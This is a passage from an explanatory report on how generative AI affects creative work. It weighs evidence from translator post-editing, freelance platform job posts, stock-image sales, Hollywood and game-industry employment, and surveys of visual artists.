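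Workers who kept creative control of the central tasks recovered most of the lost pay, according to Kim and colleagues. For example, an illustrator might draw the main character by hand, use AI for the background, and tell the client so. Contracts that ruled out a pay cut also reduced the pay penalty. Salaried editors often have that protection, but freelancers who negotiate each job separately usually don't.

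Freelancers can also say nothing about their AI use. In the experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), about 30 percent of the workers asked wanted information about their reliance on AI left out of their feedback. They had reason to worry, since *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) found that people would give up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. Neither experiment involved media clients, who may care more about the deadline and the result than about whether AI was used. Still, freelancers who expect a penalty will hide their AI use, which will make it harder for clients to check for the factual and rights problems that come with generated material.

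### Translators and the machine's first draft

Translation shows how this can develop over a longer period. Translators used to write the first draft and then revise it. In post-editing, a machine writes the draft and a person is paid to correct it. *Integrating Artificial and Human Intelligence for Efficient Translation* (2019) describes the intended division of work, in which the machine quickly proposes a text and the translator makes sure it keeps the original meaning and suits the context and audience.

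Fields with predictable vocabulary adopted machine translation early. *Beyond the black mirror effect* recounts how better systems then brought it into more creative work, including film and television. Subtitles also have to be short enough to read before they leave the screen, so a subtitler may still need to rewrite a machine translation that is correct.

Who decides to use the machine also matters. Some translators use it for dull passages but not for jokes. But *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that clients often run the text through AI first and treat the result as mostly complete, which leaves the translator "fixing" it. Some translators in the study felt pressure to work faster than their own standards allowed.

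#### Why a good-looking draft can take longer to fix

An editor can spot some mistranslations by reading the English, but can find others only by listening to the original dialogue. The French idiom for standing someone up mentions a rabbit, so a bad translation might read "He put me a rabbit", which is clearly wrong. The Spanish "Estoy constipado" means "I have a cold", but a bad translation might read "I'm constipated", which is correct English and could be plausible in a hospital comedy.

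As machine translation improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Editors therefore have to compare every line with the original, even if most lines are fine. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that repairing fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch.

Clients nevertheless tend to pay less for post-editing than for ordinary translation. Suppose a translation normally pays $200 and takes eight hours, or $25 an hour. The client supplies a machine draft and offers 60 percent, or $120. If the draft is good and the job takes four hours, the translator earns $30 an hour. If the draft is full of plausible errors and the job takes seven hours, the translator earns about $17 an hour. The translator earns less than the usual rate if the job takes more than 4.8 hours, and may not know how good the draft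 is before accepting. A fixed discount therefore moves the risk of a bad draft from the client to the translator. An hourly rate would leave more of that risk with the client.

#### What the surveys show

In a 2025 survey by GTS Translation, 88 percent of translators did post-editing at least occasionally. Nearly half said that AI and post-editing had significantly influenced what clients expected to pay, and another 37 percent said they had somewhat. tcworld's *The state of machine translation post editing* reports that the survey had hundreds of respondents. Because GTS sells translation and the survey covers many kinds of translator, the exact figures may not apply to subtitlers.

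The best recent survey of subtitlers and others who translate film and television predates ChatGPT. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe*, by Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, surveyed 1,966 of them between June and September 2022, when concern about pay and conditions was growing. *Audiovisual Translators' Working Conditions*, a summary by their European federation, AVTE, says that 95 percent were freelancers. The respondents had about ten years' experience on average, and 68 percent had at least a master's degree. Generative AI can't explain problems they reported before it was widely available, but a workforce made up almost entirely of freelancers is in a weak position to refuse new cuts to its rates.

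British translators give a more mixed account. *Translators work-related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) draws on 2024 responses from 381 members of their professional body. They were moderately satisfied with their work overall, but gave lower scores for control over it and for the sustainability of their careers. In written answers, some said they were seriously considering leaving because AI had reduced their workload. A survey of current members misses anyone who has already left.

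Post-edited subtitles can be good enough that clients have little reason to go back to translation from scratch. In *Quality assessment of machine-translated post-edited subtitles*, 64 percent of the Brazilian translators who judged a set of them reported no language problems, and none explicitly said that a machine had produced the first draft. This makes it harder for subtitlers to persuade clients that paying a lower rate for post-editing harms the programme.

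The comparison with video has limits. A translator can change one word in a line, while an artist may have to regenerate a whole image to fix one part. Clients can also see when a picture looks wrong, but often can't read the translation they are paying for. Still, designers have started to describe something similar. One told Hasan that clients now generate an idea with AI and send it to her as the brief, and she has to redo it.

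In a position paper, Rajpal predicts that correction work will disappear too, as machines get better at finding their own mistakes. He also worries about what correction work does to translators' skills in the meantime. For now, the translation precedent mainly shows that a machine can save time while people remain necessary, and that those people can still lose some of their pay.

### Could lower costs bring more work?

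The optimistic view is that people order more production when it gets cheaper. The collapsing building in *El Eternauta*, for example, would otherwise have been too expensive. Gerut reports that Sarandos told investors savings would "likely be reinvested into more content". Netflix expects to increase its content spending by 10 percent in 2026, compared with average growth of 8 percent over the previous five years.

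Some of the 10 percent increase in Netflix's overall budget pays for live events such as sport, which give little work to animators or effects artists. The increase also doesn't show whether Netflix will order enough extra scenes to make up for any savings from AI. If AI halves the cost of a certain kind of scene, Netflix would have to order twice as many to keep spending the same amount on them.

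Translation is a warning that workers don't necessarily share in their industry's growth. ITI, the British translators' professional body, describes a growing industry, worth nearly $32 billion in 2025, in which translators face lower rates and tighter deadlines. More translation is getting done, but agencies and software companies can take a larger share of the money, and clients can buy more words for the same budget.

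Individuals may also benefit by taking on larger projects. A freelance animator who could once make only short clips might now deliver a whole advertisement and charge accordingly. One web developer told Hasan that a senior graphic designer could now do the work of four people. That would benefit the senior designer, but if all four people worked at that pace, clients would have to order four times as much design to keep them all employed.

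The same problem applies to smaller gains. Suppose a freelancer does ten jobs a month at $100 each. AI halves the time per job, and the price falls to $70. The freelancer now needs about 14 jobs to earn the same $1,000, and can finish them in less than three quarters of the original hours. An energetic freelancer may well find four more jobs. But if every freelancer tries this, some will earn less unless clients order 43 percent more work in total. The number of jobs that clients post on freelance platforms is therefore a better test of the optimistic view than the success of any one freelancer.

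## Has demand for freelance creative work fallen?

Clients on freelance platforms have asked for much less writing since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The evidence of a decline in design and illustration is weaker and more mixed. Video and animation still made up a growing share of job posts on Upwork in the first half of 2026, although the total number of posts may have been falling.

When a marketplace that sells ready-made stock images began allowing AI images, its total sales rose a lot, but sales of pictures made without AI fell by more than a quarter.

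### Why researchers study freelance platforms

A fall in demand for creative work shows up sooner on freelance platforms than in salaried jobs. Clients on a platform buy one logo or one video edit at a time and can stop whenever they like, while a company may keep a salaried designer for years after the work has changed. Each job post has a date, a description, a list of skills and usually a budget, so researchers can count how many clients wanted a logo in the months before and after an image generator came out. Freelancers' profiles also list their past jobs, earnings and ratings.

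According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, freelancers mostly sell single tasks, which AI can replace more easily than the full set of tasks in a salaried job. A fall in demand on freelance platforms may therefore overstate AI's effect on salaried work.

### How difference-in-differences works

Demand may already have been falling when an AI tool came out, so comparing job posts from before and after its release can't show how much of a drop the tool caused. Most platform studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

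Suppose monthly posts for illustration fall from 1,000 to 800 after an image generator comes out, while posts for work that the generator can't do fall from 1,000 to 950. Illustration is down 20 percent and the comparison work is down 5 percent, so the estimated effect is a fall of 15 percentage points. By this estimate, illustration would have had 950 posts without AI, 150 more than it did. Studies that use logarithms would instead report a fall of about 16 percent, because they compare 800 with 950.

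The method assumes that the two kinds of work would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers can check whether they moved together before the release, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards. The estimate also goes wrong if AI affects the comparison work:

| Effect of AI on the comparison work | Comparison posts without AI | True effect on illustration |
|---|---:|---:|
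| None | 950 | 150 posts lost |
| AI removed 30 posts | 980 | 180 posts lost |
| AI added 50 posts | 900 | 100 posts lost |

A researcher would see the same data in all three cases and estimate a loss of 150 posts each time.

A relative fall in demand can also be mostly missed growth. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of skills. After ChatGPT's release, posts for skills that a language model could replace fell by 7 percent. Demand for unaffected skills grew, so the estimated fall relative to them was 25 percent. This implies that demand for the replaceable skills would otherwise have grown by roughly 24 percent.

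Demand fell most for narrow kinds of writing, by 59 percent for "About Us" pages and 52 percent for property descriptions and similar writing. Posts for chatbot development nearly tripled. The fall in replaceable work was concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Teutloff and colleagues classified skills by what language models could do, so their results are a better guide for copywriters than for illustrators.

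### The first year of image generators

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) provides the best-known estimate for image work. It analyses about 1.2 million fixed-price posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed platform. The comparison group is data entry, audio services and video services, which the paper classes as "manual-intensive" work.

In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing, software and engineering fell by 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Posts for writing alone fell by 30 percent. After DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out in the summer of 2022, posts for image work fell by about 17 percent over a year, including falls of about 18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modelling.

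The estimate for writing is much more robust than the one for design. The method gives every country in the sample equal weight, so a small country counts as much as the United States. The paper also reports each category's share of all posts, which allows a rough check on the platform as a whole:

| | Share of posts before | Share of posts after | Change relative to comparison work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
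| Writing | 10.0% | 7.9% | −29% |
| Comparison work, before and after ChatGPT | 12.4% | 13.6% | |
| Graphic design | 22.2% | 24.3% | −1% |
| Comparison work, before and after image generators | 12.2% | 13.5% | |

The rough check gives almost the same answer as the full method for writing, but for graphic design it gives a fall of about 1 percent instead of 18. Demirci and colleagues also tried a statistical model better suited to small counts, which put the fall in image posts at about 12 percent. Design posts may well have fallen in the typical country while changing little in the largest markets. The image comparison also rests on only five categories of work, so one unusual category could change the result considerably.

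*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After image generators came out, the number of jobs that design, image editing and art freelancers got each month fell 2.1 percent relative to other freelancers, and their earnings fell 5.2 percent. Writers had almost identical losses after ChatGPT came out.

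A good record didn't protect freelancers, and top-rated ones may even have lost more, though many of those results were too noisy to confirm this. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped weaker freelancers catch up, or that top freelancers kept their prices high while a cheap substitute appeared. They couldn't tell which explanation was right because they couldn't see who used AI.

The falls of 2 percent and 17 percent come from studies that measure different things. Hui and colleagues could see only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. Suppose 50 designers share 100 jobs a month, or two each. If the number of jobs then drops to 80 and nine designers close their accounts, the remaining 41 have 1.95 jobs each. That is a fall of only 2.4 percent per designer, although the total number of jobs has fallen by 20 percent.

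Other early studies disagree about image work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no clear effect of the first public image generators on image-related jobs, and suggests that the tools weren't yet powerful enough. This is believable because the generators of 2022 often garbled lettering and hands. *AI and Jobs* (2023) counted the jobs that clients filled, and found that they fell in some fields after ChatGPT's release but rose by about 17 percent in game design and development. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of Kenyan freelancers, cites the disagreement over images as a sign of how hard these effects are to measure in detail. Demand for design probably fell in the first year, but any drop from a few percent to nearly 20 percent is plausible.

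### Video and design on Upwork by 2026

Staff at OpenAI and Upwork have published newer figures. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, report how each kind of work's share of Upwork posts changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The last column works out the change relative to the earlier share:

| Category | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change |
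|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.30% | 1.34% | +3% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |

The fall in writing continued well past ChatGPT's first year. Graphic design's share stayed roughly the same, while illustration lost about a ninth of its share. Video's share grew by about a third between early 2023 and late 2025.

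These are shares, though, and a share can rise while the number of posts falls. A drop of about 14 percent in total posts over the year would cancel out video's latest gain, from 8.6 to 9.98 percent of Upwork posts. Chin and colleagues don't give the totals, but they do say that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, which implies that the total shrank over those two years.

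Some of the growth in video work may also come from a new kind of job that involves AI. Video production made up a growing share of the tasks in AI-related posts between 2023 and 2025, and some clients wanted AI-generated video along with editing and motion graphics. An editor who refuses to use AI generators might gain little from these posts.

AI-related posts had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other posts in the same category and month. The hourly rates offered were only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The higher budgets therefore seem to come mainly from bigger projects. These figures cover all kinds of work, including software, and compare different projects, so an editor can't expect to earn more just by adding AI to the same job.

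Other evidence on total demand is less encouraging. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company card and bill payment provider, to track firms that bought work on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. More than half of the firms that spent money on these platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing there in the same quarter of 2025. Total spending on the platforms had started to shrink by the third quarter of 2024.

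Many of those firms would have stopped anyway, because a new company might need a logo only once. Stevens doesn't report how many firms stopped over a similar period before ChatGPT. He finds that the firms that had relied most on freelancers cut back the most, and spent only about three extra cents on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut. He takes this as evidence of enormous savings. But most of the cuts may have had nothing to do with AI, especially as these firms had spent more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the months he used as a baseline. The data also don't separate design from programming.

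Upwork cut its forecast for 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, partly because it expects faster automation by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026). The new forecast also assumes no improvement in the labour market. Like the payment data, it covers every kind of work on the platform.

### Stock images: more sales, but fewer for human-made pictures

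Stock-image sites allow a cleaner test. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest, which began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022 if sellers labelled them. The site did not allow AI-generated images of real brands because of copyright concerns, so sellers could use AI to make pictures of tennis balls but not of a Starbucks café. They collected about 3.3 million images and used 395 brand-related search terms as the comparison group for about 1,445 others.

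Comparing images with other images on the same site is much better than comparing graphic design with data entry. The site also charges the same price for every image, so steady sales can't conceal a fall in prices.

Goldberg presented newer estimates in May 2026, and the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) summarises them:

| Measure | All images | Images made without AI |
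|---|---:|---:|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 pictures the site would have sold without the change, it now sells 182, of which 72 are by people working without AI and 110 are AI images. Both sides of the argument about cheaper production are right here, because buyers did want more pictures when the supply grew, but the extra sales didn't go to the people who had been making them.

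Sales of images made without AI fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so the average artist who carried on sold about as many as before. Some of the artists who stopped may have switched to selling AI images, in which case they did not necessarily lose income.

The exact figures are uncertain. The 2025 version estimated a 39 percent rise in total sales, less than half the newer estimate. Goldberg and Lam could also see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times. The brand pictures were also an unusual market. Before the change, 82 percent of new ones sold, compared with 24 percent of the others.

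*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found similar crowding on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. After a prominent image generator came out, illustrators who didn't rely on AI uploaded significantly less, and those who drew characters popular with AI users cut back the most. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one picture to the next, but this may change as generators get better at continuity. The study measured uploads rather than sales, so it is better evidence about illustrators' motivation and audience than about their income.

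*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that a large number of new AI titles reduced Amazon sales of human-written genre fiction and other self-published genre books. The drop came from the number of AI books, so each one didn't have to be as good as a human-written book to reduce sales. An illustrator selling from a catalogue has the same problem when buyers must scroll past thousands of AI images to find the illustrator's work.

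### Could something else explain the falls?

#### The comparison work may have changed too

Demirci and colleagues included video services in their comparison group, and Brookings lists video editing among the kinds of work that early AI tools barely affected. That was reasonable in 2022, but a study of 2026 couldn't use video as a comparison because generators now make video directly.

The choice of comparison group matters even in the early data. Video's share of posts rose from 2.9 to 3.6 percent after image generators came out. If cheap AI pictures led clients to order more videos, the comparison group grew because of AI, and the estimated fall in design work is too large. AI may also have replaced some of the data entry work in the comparison group, which could make the estimated fall too small.

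Freelancers also move between fields. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which higher-skilled freelancers applied for a wider range of jobs after AI arrived. An illustrator who starts bidding for video work takes jobs from editors in the comparison group. Studies that compare the two groups' earnings would then underestimate the harm, because both groups are worse off.

#### Clients may have gone elsewhere

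Fewer job posts on a platform don't always mean less freelance work. After a good first job, a client may hire the same designer directly, so the platform doesn't record the later orders. Clients may also move to another platform. Stevens's payment data cover seven marketplaces, so they would show a move from Upwork to Fiverr but not a private arrangement. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms and that clients don't easily replace online hiring with local hiring, which makes these shifts less of a concern for the early results.

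If an employee starts using AI to make banners that the company used to buy from a freelancer, the freelancer loses the work even though a person still does it. Data from freelance platforms would correctly show a loss for freelancers, but it would be wrong to count that as a job lost to the whole economy.

#### Prices can fall while the number of jobs stays the same

If clients order 100 logos a month and the price falls from $100 to $60 each, the number of job posts doesn't change, but designers earn 40 percent less. The freelancers Hasan interviewed described this kind of pressure. In the Upwork data, designers' earnings fell more than their number of jobs did, which suggests they earned about 3 percent less per job.

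Average budgets can make demand look stronger than it is. Among clients who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets for writing and coding jobs rose by about 6 percent relative to the comparison work. This doesn't necessarily mean that freelancers earned more. If a platform has ten $50 jobs and ten $150 jobs, and AI takes over all the $50 jobs, the average budget rises from $100 to $150 while total spending falls by a quarter, even if the price of each remaining job stays the same.

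The content of a job can also change. According to Rajpal, some clients on these platforms, like translation clients, now pay people to correct AI drafts. A count of posts would miss this change, because a request to write an article and a request to fix an AI-written one each count as one post.

#### More people may be competing for each job

A designer can lose work because demand falls or because more people compete for it, and Hui and colleagues say they can't separate the two. Counts of job posts measure demand more directly, and they fell in the early studies. Freelancers also faced more competition, with bids per post rising by about 9 percent in writing and coding relative to the comparison work. But a change in posts isn't the same as a change in paid work, because clients leave many posts unfilled. Demirci and colleagues saw award rates as low as 25 percent.

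#### The pandemic boom was ending

The early studies begin in 2021 or January 2022, when many businesses had recently moved online and needed websites, logos and product pictures. Some of that demand was bound to fade. Difference-in-differences corrects for a slump that affects every kind of work equally, but not for one that affects design more than data entry.

In Demirci and colleagues' data, job posts for image work and the comparison posts followed similar trends before the image generators came out, which supports the comparison. Hui and colleagues also compared freelancers with their own results in the same months a year earlier. This accounts for seasonal changes such as summer holidays, but a decline caused by the end of a boom would still look like an effect of AI.

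The timing and pattern of the losses help to distinguish the effect of AI from a general slump. Demirci and colleagues used Google searches such as "ChatGPT writing" to measure interest in using ChatGPT for each kind of work. The kinds of work with more of these searches lost more job posts, which we would expect if clients were trying AI, but not from a general slump. They ran this check only for ChatGPT, so the evidence that AI caused the losses remains stronger for writing than for design.

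## Are studios, agencies and newsrooms employing fewer people because of AI?

American film and television companies employ far fewer people than they did in 2022, but AI probably explains little of the fall up to 2024. Few studios could use it for finished pictures by then, and strikes, smaller streaming budgets and productions moving abroad were all reducing employment. AI's share of the losses since 2024 is harder to judge.

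The clearest sign that AI may be affecting salaried work is that employers across the American economy have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI could partly do. Media workers are only a small part of that group.

Four kinds of evidence help to answer the question:

| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | How much of an occupation's work AI could do | A high score doesn't mean that anyone has used AI or lost a job |
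| Payroll and official statistics | How many people employers pay | The records don't give the reason for a change |
| Surveys | What workers or managers have experienced or believe | The results depend on who answers |
| Forecasts | What somebody expects to happen | The prediction may be too vague to check |

### Film, television and news jobs since 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) reports that the American film and video industry recently employed about 100,000 fewer people than at its peak in October 2022. Cinemas have kept roughly the same number of staff since July 2022, so the losses are in production.

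A yearly index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* (2026), also counts self-employed people in film and video:

| Year | Employment (2022 = 100) | Change from the year before |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 89.4 | |
| 2022 | 100.0 | +11.9% |
| 2023 | 92.1 | −7.9% |
| 2024 | 85.3 | −7.4% |
| 2025 | 84.1 | −1.4% |

More than 90 percent of the fall had happened by 2024. Narayan and colleagues found that effects artists still rarely used generative AI for finished pictures in early 2025, so it is unlikely to have displaced many of them before then. It may have replaced some work in concept art and storyboards, where studios adopted it sooner. The fall also looks smaller when measured from 2021, because employment jumped by 12 percent in 2022. The 2025 figure is only 6 percent below the 2021 level.

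The decline has continued since AI spread through post-production. Film and sound recording companies had 337,400 employees in March 2026, 13,300 fewer than a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). They lost another 3,600 jobs in June (Manfredi, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, 2026).

Broadcasters and other content providers had 334,200 employees in March, down 5,800 in a year. This group includes some newsrooms, but newspapers are counted under publishing, which has lost more than 70,000 jobs in four years. Newspapers were cutting staff long before ChatGPT, because their advertising had moved online.

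The official categories are less helpful for advertising and games. Advertising agencies come under professional services, so news reports about the "information sector" leave them out. Game publishers come under software. Agencies also hire and dismiss people as their clients' budgets rise and fall, so job losses there aren't necessarily due to AI.

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 jobs lost across American creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. The only comparable losses came with the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The last year's losses were close to the four-year average, so they don't seem to have sped up as AI improved. However, the effects of the strikes should have faded by now, and AI could have replaced them as a cause.

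InternetUA's *Зникло понад 200 тисяч робочих місць* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politano's analysis, says that graphic design, broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording have shrunk since ChatGPT came out, while museums and the performing arts have grown. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing work on digital products. But museums and theatres were recovering from pandemic closures while streaming companies were cutting back, so it could have appeared without AI.

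### Strikes, streaming budgets and relocation

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and its actors followed in July. Employment in film and sound recording fell from 426,900 in May to 390,000 in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* (2026). The strikes stopped productions, so crew members who weren't on strike lost work too. The strikes can't explain the whole decline, because employment was even lower in 2024, after both had ended.

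Streaming companies spent heavily on new series to attract subscribers and then ordered fewer, which leaves less work for editors whether or not a studio uses AI. Axios (2026) attributes the job losses partly to the end of this spending boom, company mergers and production leaving the United States.

Relocation has been large enough to matter a great deal. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) summarises a report that several Hollywood unions commissioned on productions by the major American studios:

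| Share filmed at least partly in the United States | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Films | 66% | 54% |
| Television episodes | 96% | 70% |
| Cast and crew on films | 72% | 43% |
| Cast and crew on television | 86% | 58% |

If the studios hired the same total number of people for their films, the fall from 72 to 43 percent would mean 40 percent fewer jobs on films shot at least partly in the United States. The unions want help to keep production in the country, so they have a reason to emphasise relocation. Still, the change is big enough that a fall in American employment is, by itself, weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

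*LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports a county analysis which found that production of cinema films in Los Angeles fell by 52 percent between 2019 and 2025. Entertainment employment there has fallen 36 percent since 2022, and a planned studio merger could eliminate more jobs.

A better test would compare different occupations in the same city. A carpenter who builds sets and a compositor both lose work when a film moves abroad, but AI threatens the compositor much more directly. If compositing jobs fell much faster than carpentry jobs, AI would be a more likely cause. The monthly totals for the film industry can't show this difference because they combine all these workers. Comparing the number of people credited on similar productions would also help, because AI could change how many people a crew needs, while relocation changes where they work.

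### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers use exposure scores to look for AI's effect across many occupations. To score an occupation, they take a list of its tasks, such as O*NET's list for film editors, and estimate how much of each task a language model could do. Brookings describes several projects that combine these scores with employment records to see whether the more exposed occupations are doing worse.

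*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares how employment in each has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the more exposed jobs now have 89 and the less exposed jobs have 110. The study's main figure is 19 percent, because 89 is 19 percent lower than 110. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

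Older workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. They were leaving exposed jobs less often than before, so a rise in dismissals can't explain it. A design agency could produce this pattern by not replacing juniors who leave. It would have no layoffs to announce, and nobody could identify a particular person who had lost a job to AI. Base pay in exposed jobs hasn't fallen to match, whereas the freelancers in earlier studies said clients were pushing prices down.

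#### Designers, editors and technicians

The 19 percent figure isn't an estimate for media jobs. Graphic designers, art directors and producers are in the second most exposed group, where managers, lawyers and financial analysts far outnumber them. Film editors and audio-visual technicians aren't among the 50 largest occupations in any of the five groups. The study's examples of individual occupations include software developers and customer service agents.

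The results for the designers' group are also less certain than they first appear. In a sample of firms with records going back to 2018, employment of young workers in this group grew 14.5 percentage points less than in the least exposed group. When the researchers accounted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the difference fell to 6.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Graduates may be having trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment hides some of its effect.

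The payroll data covers film work poorly. The main sample includes only full-time employees of firms that appear in the records every month for five and a half years, so a company set up to make one film would not be included. The sample also has very few firms with fewer than ten employees, so a small animation studio could close without affecting the result.

The exposure score is a poor guide to visual work because it measures what language models can do. It may capture a graphic designer's emails and presentations better than their drawings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to Claude, but not consistently in those where people mostly used it for help. This supports the idea that AI is replacing some junior work, but Claude is mainly used for text and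 code, so these records are also a poor guide to visual work.

Critics objected to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper as soon as the first version came out in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Some differences between AI-exposed jobs and others began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap. The researchers acknowledge both points and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. But it grew from 15 to 19 percent between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which makes high rates a less convincing explanation. This growth also gives junior designers a reason to worry, even without figures for their own occupation.

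### What visual artists report

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. The group included illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists.

| Response | Share |
|---|---:|
| Never use generative AI at work | 85% |
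| Strongly dislike it | 92% |
| Report disruption to their employment or business | 61% |
| Report weaker job security or client stability | 75% |
| Report fewer opportunities for income | 90% |
| Report lower income | 54% |
| Face shorter deadlines | 33% |

Far more artists said they had fewer opportunities than said their income had fallen, and 43 percent said AI hadn't changed their income. Some may have replaced the work they lost, or may be describing a market that feels worse but hasn't yet reduced their income.

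Jiang and colleagues' recruitment method probably favoured critics of AI. They recruited 35 people through trusted artists and flyers at a convention. The other 343 came through online communities, after the first author, a professional illustrator, invited artists in their network to share a form on sites such as Bluesky and Tumblr. Applicants had to provide evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio, but this didn't make the sample representative.

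Two thirds of the participants identified as LGBTQ+, compared with 28 percent in a large survey of game workers. This suggests that the form circulated in particular communities, and artists who share a network often share opinions. The invitation said that the study was about AI's impact on the workplace, and participants were not paid for the survey, so artists with a complaint had more reason to respond than those who hadn't noticed much change.

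This kind of selection can change a survey's result a lot. If artists who had suffered disruption were three times as likely to respond as the rest, a true rate of 34 percent would produce the survey's 61 percent. Nobody knows the actual difference in response rates. But artists who had already left the profession may have been less likely to see the survey, in which case it missed some of the harm.

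By contrast, nearly all the designers and media workers Hasan interviewed used generative AI. We can't infer from either group how many artists worldwide use it.

In the written answers, artists whose clients or bosses discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or worked directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputations. Artists under pressure to use AI were more likely to have formal jobs, where managers expected it to save time. One illustrator said that publishing clients strongly enforced bans on AI, while advertising clients were less strict. An art director said their employer had fired them, but an illustrator and printer said AI had brought in more customers who valued handmade work.

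### Layoffs in the games industry

*2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), from the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, has a much larger sample of more than 2,300 people, including programmers, artists and managers. The survey ran from 4 November to 5 December 2025, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*.

In the previous 12 months, 17 percent of the respondents had lost a job through layoffs, and another 11 percent had lost one in the year before that. Nearly half of these people hadn't found another job. GDC also asked people affected by layoffs which reasons their employers had given, and they could choose up to three:

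| Employer's reason | Share |
|---|---:|
| Restructuring | 43% |
| Budget cuts | 38% |
| Market conditions | 38% |
| Cancelled project | 32% |
| Change of strategy | 31% |
| Automation or AI | 6% |

According to the employers, AI was a minor cause of the job cuts. "Restructuring" could include plans to use more AI, but many companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic boom in games and were short of money.

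AI also seems unlikely to have been replacing artists on a large scale at the time, given how respondents used it. Only 36 percent used generative AI at work, mostly for research, brainstorming and routine tasks such as email. Nineteen percent of those users, or about 7 percent of all respondents, made game assets with it. These figures don't rule out job losses in particular studios, because one artist can make many assets and the tools have since improved.

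Respondents' opinions of AI are much worse than the reasons given for layoffs would suggest. In GDC's 2026 survey, 52 percent of respondents thought AI was harming the game industry, and among visual and technical artists the share was 64 percent. The overall figure was 30 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in 2024, but GDC warns that comparisons between years are unreliable because it changed its questions and widened its sample in 2026.

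GDC gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which covers only chance variation in a random sample, not bias from who chose to take part. More than half of the respondents lived in the United States, where layoffs were more common, so the 17 percent figure could be too high for the industry worldwide.

### The forecast of 200,000 disrupted jobs

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024) predicted that generative AI would disrupt about 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026. The Animation Guild union and three artists' groups commissioned the report.

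The consultants surveyed 300 executives and managers in November and December 2023. They asked whether AI would consolidate or replace job titles in each manager's division over the next three years, and what percentage of jobs it would affect. From the answers they calculated a "displacement score" for each industry, and then used employment statistics and other data on occupations to turn the scores into numbers of jobs:

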